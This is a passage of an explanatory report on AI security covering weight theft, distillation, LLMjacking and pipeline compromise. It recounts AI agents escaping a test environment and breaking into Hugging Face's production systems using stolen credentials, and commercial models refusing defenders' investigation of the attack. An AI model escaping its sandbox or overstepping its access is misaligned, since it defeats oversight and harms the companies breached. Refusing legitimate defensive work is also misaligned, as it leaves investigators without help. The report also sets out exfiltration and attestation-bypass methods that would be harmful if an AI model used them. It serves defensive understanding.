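Later work on weight security mostly builds on RAND's study. Sella Nevo and his five co-authors wanted to give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a model is protected, and against whom. They reviewed published attacks and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four had previously worked at such companies. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, and experts on insider threats.

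The researchers compiled 38 methods of attack from this material and grouped them into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and getting around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers), eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. The researchers included a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

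The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only common security measures. Nevo and his colleagues took rough averages of these scores, and generally placed each security measure in the lowest level where it was needed against a feasible attack. Each of the five resulting levels includes all the measures from the levels below it.

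| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
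| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Limits on output enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. An expensive system for detecting malicious code won't protect the weights if an engineer left a second copy in a test bucket. SL2 also doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

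The experts broadly agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the two highest. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed judgement. RAND did not test any level against records of actual breaches, and such records would be incomplete. Many of its interviewees said the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

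### What developers have done since

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The following May, in the talk *Security*, a co-leader of a group working towards SL5 estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that the companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is one well-placed person's guess.

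Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month under a security standard it calls ASL-3. The company says in its announcement that it uses more than 100 controls. One requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. About 5 percent of Anthropic's employees then worked in security or closely related jobs.

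The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. Since 14 May 2025 it has also excluded "sophisticated insiders", according to the change log of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) has revised several times. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Before the change, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

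This makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, and employees with access to the weights have the best opportunity to steal them. Anthropic has controls that would hinder such employees, including the second approval, but does not claim that they are sufficient.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that requires it to publish plans for improving security. It describes the aims in these plans as public goals, not hard commitments. The public version also leaves out some details of Anthropic's current protections to avoid helping attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and its auditors to assess whether the protections work.

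The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the highest security level, SL5, on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as including AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security officials. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same aim.

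The draft describes a network with no outside connection, in which only machines in "weight enclaves" can access the weights directly. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only approved and signed code, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. They also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They mainly consider a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A model that answers the public over the internet would have to run outside such a network.

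### Known leaks

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

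In both leaks, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so no sophisticated break-in was needed. This suggests that partners and customers deserve at least as much attention as foreign hackers. But two cases are a small sample, and careless leaks are much easier to discover than successful spying, because a thief who wants to use a model secretly has no reason to publish it. Developers might also not disclose thefts they discover. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US rules should treat the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

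### Limits on outgoing traffic

Egress limits cap the amount or rate of data leaving the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for them, which is that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they broke in. The limits rely on weights being much larger than written answers.

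The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the outgoing rate in bits per second. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The slower rate is still enough to send about 20,000 words of plain text per second, so a text service of moderate size could work within it.

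Compression shortens these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a thief can accept much cruder compression than a company that has to serve customers, because the thief can repair the damage afterwards with more training. The researchers shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

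| Model | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, 8 bits each | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A trillion weights, 1.15 bits each | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| 32 billion weights, 16 bits each (the larger Olmo 3) | 8.5 minutes | 6 days |

The middle row may be too pessimistic about defenders' prospects. Brown and colleagues claim that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss, but they report multiple-choice scores for only two small models. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, had its score fall from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it also received far less retraining. They measured how well several other small models predicted text after retraining. Their claim of 100-fold compression rests mainly on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and they report no test of whether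 that model still worked.

Like compression, using many routes at once makes theft faster. If a data centre has 100 exits, each limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief using all of them could copy the terabyte in about 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic. Brown and colleagues also consider an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in a service's normal answers to many accounts. Under their assumptions, copying a model the size of GPT-4 from a text-only service would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, it would take 118 days, or less than four with compression. A service that sends out pictures, sound or video needs a much higher limit, which offers less protection.

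Slowing down a theft helps only if the security team might notice it. If the team has a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, a 93-day theft has less than a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed, while a 13-day theft has about a 50 percent chance. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of only 0.1 percent, at which even the 93-day theft would probably succeed.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits on outgoing data with a check that answers match what the model would have produced. It also recommends that serving machines send data only in reply to requests, and that developers verify their customers' identities. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the most capable model would send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. This would allow a much lower limit, but users would get the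 weaker model's writing.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate users without stopping thieves. Anthropic has had preliminary limits since 2025 and hopes to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish stealing the weights before being noticed. It reports that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out where its data were going.

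In the cloud, exceptions to an egress limit matter as much as the limit itself. The hospital company has to copy checkpoints from the neocloud to its own bucket at a hyperscaler, and a limit low enough to hinder a thief would also hinder this copying. If the company exempts the route, anyone who takes over the account that copies the checkpoints can use the route too. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media instead. Egress limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and they do little to protect small models, as the last row of the table suggests.

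A watermark can help trace a stolen copy of a model. For example, a developer could mark each partner's copy differently to identify which one leaked. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in one layer of a model to record where and when that copy was made, and they could still read the code after further training. They didn't test whether a thief who looked for the code could remove it.

### Confidential computing and attestation

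Encryption usually protects data in storage and on the network. Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use, by having the processor set aside memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The owner of the weights is somewhere else, however, and needs evidence that the protection is really on. Attestation provides it, roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise that key's signature.
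2. When the machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it loads and closes the protected memory to everything else on the machine.
3. The owner of the weights sends a random number. The chip returns a report with that number, the hashes and its security settings, and signs it. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from sending an old report.
4. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.
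5. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine decrypts them only inside the protected memory.

This would let the neocloud's administrators run the hospital company's model without being able to read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for large services.

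A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip was running particular software with its protections on, but not that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user copy memory, attestation will succeed anyway. Thiergart and colleagues add that current systems cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. Attestation also doesn't show whether someone poisoned the model before encrypting it.

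AI chips also depend on other parts of the server for protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may get past the AI chip's as well. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can themselves block access from the rest of the machine. They point to a 2024 research design that works this way, but warn that such features take years to reach commercial chips.

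Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This exclusion became more important in October 2025, when academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing between them. This is a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from patterns in a system's behavior without breaking the encryption. On some fully updated machines, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could produce a convincing report for a machine with no protection. The researchers showed that this also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips.

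The attack needs physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the cloud provider's own staff, who are among the people confidential computing is supposed to guard against. The hospital company would still gain a good deal from confidential computing, because a curious administrator is more likely to use a remote login than to wire a device into the memory. A developer worried about foreign states would also need guarded buildings and tamper-resistant chips, as the SL5 draft requires.

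### Is it worth protecting weights if open models are close behind?

Some people object that protecting model weights achieves little. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a thief could wait and download something equivalent for free. Strict security also slows research and has ongoing financial costs. Protecting American weights would not stop a rival state from training its own model. Anthropic, which strongly favours protecting weights, says the most dangerous model may be one that such a state trains in secret.

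The objection is fairly persuasive for an ordinary commercial model near the end of its life, but weaker for a new model with a dangerous ability. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, for example, a six-month lead gives defenders time to repair many of them before everyone has a similar model, and a theft on the first day removes that time. The lag is also measured on models that companies have released. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the most valuable models will increasingly be ones that developers use internally for research, and a thief could get one of these before the public knew it existed.

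The lag also depends on security. If thieves regularly obtained closed models, they could use them to improve their own, and the lag would shrink further. The value of each month of delay depends on how dangerous the models become, and experts disagree about that at least as much as they do about SL5. RAND deliberately leaves this question open and says that its security levels do not imply how much security any particular model needs.

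For the hospital company, the lag hardly matters. It started from an open-weight model, so a thief would gain little general ability by stealing the fine-tuned version. The company has to protect whatever the model learned from its patients' letters, which no open release will make public. It needs to know where its checkpoints and backups are, delete those it no longer uses, and restrict the accounts that can read the rest. It probably doesn't need an isolated network or hardware limits on its traffic.

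## Copying or using a model without taking its weights

People often confuse weight theft with distillation and LLMjacking. In distillation, an outsider sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers to give it some of the first model's abilities. In LLMjacking, an intruder uses stolen credentials or hijacked machines to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense. Neither requires a copy of the weights, so guarding the weights file doesn't prevent either.

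| | Stolen weights | Distillation | LLMjacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim loses | Control over the whole model | Some of the model's abilities, and part of its lead over rivals | Money, and computing capacity it may need itself |
| Whether the victim can stop the loss after finding it | No, because nobody can recall the copy | Partly: blocking accounts stops further copying, but the outsider keeps the answers | Yes, by cancelling the stolen credentials and removing any accounts the intruder added |
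| Who pays for the computing | The thief | The outsider, often through cheap shared subscriptions | The victim |
| Cloud record most likely to show it | Storage download logs and outgoing traffic | Request logs and account details, often spread over several companies | Bills, usage records, and logs of new keys or newly enabled services |

Distillation is harder to detect than a hijacked account, which eventually shows up on the company's bill. To the model's developer, the queries used for distillation look like ordinary customer questions, and if they arrive through several cloud services, no single company has the full record.

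### How answers become training data

Suppose a rival wants to copy what the hospital company's model does well. It gets a login to the gateway, invents 20,000 patient histories and requests a discharge letter for each. It discards letters with obvious mistakes, then fine-tunes an open-weight model (the student) on the remaining pairs of histories and letters to write like the original (the teacher). If the task were writing code or solving mathematics problems, the rival could also test each answer automatically and keep only the correct ones.

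A company that distils its own model can train the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher produced, and so needs more examples to teach the student the same thing.

The student can pick up style, format and ways of working through a problem, but only where the questions cover them, so the rival's student would learn little about how the hospital's model answers questions on treatment guidelines. A small student may also not match a large teacher. The teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer, is especially useful because it shows the method as well as the result. Many developers hide it or show only a summary, and some distillers try to get the model to reveal it.

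An outsider who distils a model doesn't get its weights or original training data, though some answers may repeat passages the model memorised. Anthropic argues that models built by large-scale distillation are also unlikely to keep the original's safety guardrails, Fox News reports. This is plausible, since the outsider has little reason to collect refusals, but the outsider can still add safety training to the new model.

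Egress limits do little against distillation, because the answers are exactly the traffic that the service is there to send.

### The warning of September 2026

American developers had complained about distillation for more than a year before their government named companies. In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic later alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April 2026, a White House memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale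 Campaign’*. Two months later, Anthropic accused Alibaba as well.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The three US agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The last row of the table below also draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

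| Company | Period alleged | Some of the abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Legal work, writing, question answering, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, agent functions |
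| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests directly to developers, through cloud providers, and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models from one account and strip out details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide a customer's country. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. To save money, teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

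The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement. If the 16 million answers Anthropic reported averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, they totaled 16 billion tokens, or less than 0.3 percent of the tokens used in Olmo 3's first stage of training. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it would make a very large fine-tuning set. Distillation could therefore account for much of a model's skill at particular tasks even if most of its training was conventional.

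Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, but R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the original V3 report of December 2024, when most of the twelve models didn't exist yet.

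China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies, Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. Moonshot declined to comment, and none of the six accused companies immediately answered a reporter's questions (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). American officials had already made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, and researchers objected that there was no evidence for them (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

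The advisory gives more detail than those earlier claims. For example, the agencies allege that MiniMax used hidden instructions to tell Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. But their entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and abilities without supporting request logs or documents. The developers who hold such logs also compete with the accused companies. Large-scale querying through disguised accounts seems likely, since several developers and the government describe it in similar terms. It is much less certain how much the querying improved any particular Chinese model.

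### Where legitimate use ends

The agencies acknowledge that distillation is an ordinary technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models. She added that academics and other outside researchers commonly distil commercial models too, and that people largely accept this as legitimate.

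The clearest difference between legitimate and illegitimate training on a model's answers is whether its developer allowed it. Developers' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and the agencies base much of their complaint on violations of those terms. But breaking a contract is not the same as stealing, and Chinese companies are not the only ones to have trained on a rival's answers. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training. This partly supports the Chinese ministry's charge of double standards. The agencies' list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gave away.

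Deception is a stronger ground for complaint. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names, or hides their country to get around a ban, knows the developer would refuse an open request. A high volume of queries is weaker evidence on its own, because a large honest customer may send as many as a distiller.

The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night, reach their maximum usage immediately, or send as much traffic as a whole company through one subscription. Developers could then vary their answers to suspected distillers, show less reasoning, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. A hospital clearing a backlog of letters overnight would show some of the same signs. If the developer quietly gave it a weaker model, clinicians might get worse drafts and not know why. An open challenge, such as asking the customer to prove its identity, would be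 safer for honest users, but it would also warn a distiller to switch accounts.

The agencies want model developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare records, since each sees only part of a campaign. Comparing records would probably catch more distillers than any one company could alone, but it would also give more companies information about honest customers' usage.

Distillation is only partly specific to AI. It meets the working test from the first section because it depends on a system that learns its behaviour from examples. A rival could not reproduce an ordinary program just by training on its output. The copying method is therefore new, but companies have always studied competitors' products. False accounts and resellers are also familiar kinds of fraud, and most of the ways to detect distillation come from ordinary fraud prevention.

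### Running models on a stolen account

Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. They had found an intruder using stolen cloud credentials to reach Claude models, and estimated that such an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Sysdig reports that LLMjacking had become a commercial business by early 2026.

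The most detailed recent account is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published on 2 November 2026. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and some victims' total charges reached $1 million before they cut off access, according to figures quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

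Attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. Some found keys on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. In several cases the victim's AI services were off until the attackers switched them on, so a company that has never used AI can get a large AI bill. The Polish business site Infor.pl notes in *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* that the cloud provider treats the attackers' requests as normal use and charges the customer.

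Some criminals run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool access stolen by others and sell it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google infers that it could only make a profit with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second at almost $2 each, which suggests long requests to expensive models. A reseller would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to bring in $1 million, so victims probably lose much more than resellers earn.

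LLM mixers and transfer stations do similar technical work. A distiller could buy stolen access from a mixer, and an unrelated company would then pay for the copying. However, the agencies' advisory describes subscriptions bought in bulk, not stolen keys.

Some intruders also take over the machines that models run on. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese report on an earlier Google study, describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud with an exposed GitHub token. The intruder set up a public AI service there, ran a retrieval system on the company's data, and asked the cloud provider to raise the account's GPU limit. If the hospital company rents a fixed number of chips, an intruder using them may slow the model down for the wards without adding to the company's bill.

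### Attacks on gateways

A gateway is an attractive target because it often stores the keys to every model service behind it. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft in August, examines attacks on exposed AI systems. The attackers exploited the popular gateway program LiteLLM, collected credentials, and secured continued access. They also mined cryptocurrency, which does not require an AI model. In one case Google describes, an attacker used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. These attacks target gateways already in operation, unlike tampering with the LiteLLM package before anyone installs it.

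Mandiant advises companies to watch first for changes to AI accounts and services. The monthly invoice arrives too late to help. A hard limit on usage is better than an alert because it works even when nobody is available to respond, but only a separate, well-guarded account should have permission to raise it. Limits can work quickly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam's article on a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed the traffic.

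### How common it is, and how new

None of these figures measures how often LLMjacking happens. Companies are more likely to call in investigators after a $500,000 bill than after a $500 one, so investigators mostly see the worst cases. The $1 million figure is the top of the range, not an average. Europe is missing from Mandiant's list of regions, but that may only reflect which victims hired the firm.

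The trend is also hard to judge. Jamie Collier of Google's threat group told journalists that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw a whole ecosystem. CrowdStrike reports a 171 percent rise in criminal activity aimed at the cloud, but that includes credential theft and cryptocurrency mining as well as LLM abuse. Either company might also have found more because it had more customers or searched harder. Cloud providers could give a better estimate by publishing how many of their AI customers dispute charges as fraudulent, and for how much.

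Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the theft of AI access a new spin on an old technique. The working test supports this view, because the thief needs neither the model's training data nor its weights, and criminals were already using stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. The case for treating it as an AI risk is that model access is easier to resell than raw computing, charges build up in hours, and buyers can use the models for further attacks in the victim's name. Those differences make the crime faster and more profitable, but protecting credentials well and setting strict spending limits are still most of what a company can do to prevent it.

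## Compromise of data and software pipelines

Pipeline compromise is unauthorised control over a step, tool or file in the automated process that produces a model. In the hospital company's pipeline, one program copies discharge letters from the patient records, another removes names and formatting, a training job uses the cleaned text to produce the model's weights, and a build system packages the serving software into a container image.

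The writer who slipped wrong doses into 300 of the supplier's letters poisoned the data but did not compromise the pipeline, because every program at the hospital company still worked as its engineers intended. An intruder who takes over the name-stripping program can change doses too, but can also copy the letters, use the program's credentials to reach other systems, or tamper with later steps. A compromise may also involve no poisoning, as when code in a dataset file takes over the machine that opens it.

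### Why opening a data file can run code

Opening a data file can run code at several points in an AI pipeline, though most people expect data files to be passive. Office documents gained the same weakness in the 1990s with macros, small programs that could run when someone opened a letter or spreadsheet.

The best-known route for compromise is the model file. Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions on the machine that loads it. A malicious pickle file can therefore run a program as soon as it is loaded, before anyone uses the model. For years, users of PyTorch, a popular training library, normally saved weights this way because one command could save almost anything. Recent versions of PyTorch allow only a short list of functions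 by default, but users can turn this restriction off, and some older models won't load unless they do.

Model weights usually come with other files, some of which can contain code. A model's folder on a hub may include Python code for an unusual architecture, which the loading library runs if the user agrees. It may also include a template, written in a small programming language of its own, that arranges a conversation into the text the model expects.

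Datasets come in dozens of formats, so publishers sometimes add a script or configuration file that tells the loading program how to read theirs. A hub that lets visitors preview and search datasets has to run its loader on files from strangers. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) compares the machine that runs the loader to a CI runner, which automatically builds and tests the code that developers submit. The comparison is useful because engineers already know that a CI runner executes other people's code and can isolate it accordingly, but they may not think of a dataset viewer that way.

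Code that gets into a pipeline can also use any credentials it finds there. A researcher's notebook, a document that mixes notes with runnable code, usually runs with the researcher's permissions. Engineers in a hurry may give a training job access to a whole storage account because working out the exact permissions takes time and a mistake can stop a run overnight.

Some datasets contain working credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. The search found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Some would have let anyone who found them add code to widely installed software. One gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Ayrey estimates covered 3.7 percent of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. Ayrey's employer,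 Truffle Security, sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarming results, but it is fairly easy to check whether a credential works. Deleting a leaked credential from a dataset does not remove it from copies that others have downloaded, so its owner has to cancel it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI entered Hugging Face's production systems through a dataset. The agents had left a test environment, apparently in search of material about the test. Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary.

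The malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the program that loads datasets for processing. One made the program return files from the worker machine's disk, including the worker's source code. Although this flaw only exposed files, it was serious because they also included passwords and tokens. The other flaw made the program run code that the agents had supplied. Hugging Face's first account described both flaws as ways to run code, but the later version is more precise.

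From that worker, the agents gained control of the machine it ran on. They collected credentials for the cloud and for Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that software manages as one) and used them to move into several internal clusters. They sent results back through Hugging Face's public interface and through datasets they used as drop boxes. An egress limit would probably have helped as little here as against distillation, because the hub routinely sends out datasets.

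Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to 9 July, the entry into production to Saturday 11 July and the end of the agents' access to 13 July. OpenAI later published its own technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives figures from it that go beyond Hugging Face's first two accounts.

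| Account | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | A limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials; effect on customers still under review |
| Hugging Face's timeline, 27 July | Five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and operational records about searches of datasets |
| OpenAI's report, as Axios described it on 26 August | Agents' code on 41 production servers, full control of at least one, and downloads of four private code repositories |

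These accounts are compatible, since an intruder can take control of many of a company's servers but open few customer files. But someone who read only the first account would have underestimated how far the agents got. Private code can also help a later attacker, who may find flaws or more credentials in it.

#### What the agents left alone

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users run on the hub), and that it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The second finding is stronger because a company can compare a package it built with a hash it recorded at the time, provided the intruder could not change the recorded hash as well. A huge collection of files that other people uploaded is harder to check. In the later timeline, Hugging Face stated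 more firmly that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. A developer with its own hashes could check its uploads independently.

The agents' behaviour makes this finding more believable. The only customer datasets they opened seemed to concern the test, so they had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told a reporter that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they asked the service to simulate it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A criminal with the same access might have replaced a popular model or demanded a ransom. The agents' aims therefore limited the damage more than the pipeline's defences did.

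#### Thousands of failed attempts

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. It recovered many of the records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. These records make the evidence unusually detailed, though the true number of actions may be higher.

Most of the actions failed. To see why that is little comfort, suppose each attempt has a small chance p of getting the intruder a step further and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

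1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an intruder who makes 200 attempts has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with 17,600 success is practically certain. Real attempts are not independent, and many of the agents' actions only explored their surroundings. Still, the arithmetic supports Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents change an attack mainly by testing more routes and replacing failed ones faster. This makes defences that rely on attackers losing patience much weaker.

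#### How the company noticed and what it changed

Hugging Face first credited its AI-assisted monitoring with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later timeline says that alerts appeared but their severity did not rise as it should have, and that nobody understood the full attack while it was happening. The two accounts can both be true if the monitoring connected the signals late. One of the company's fixes also suggests a delay, since a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

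Hugging Face also closed the two routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. To replace its tokens, the hospital company must find every script and build job that contains one, which is tedious unless someone has kept a list.

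Hugging Face first used commercial models to investigate the attack records, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need it.

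#### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Any service that processes strangers' files has a similar problem, so Hugging Face slightly overstates the case when it calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". By the working test from the first section, the entry point was specific to AI because it depended on a dataset loader, but the credential theft and movement between clusters would look familiar to any cloud security team.

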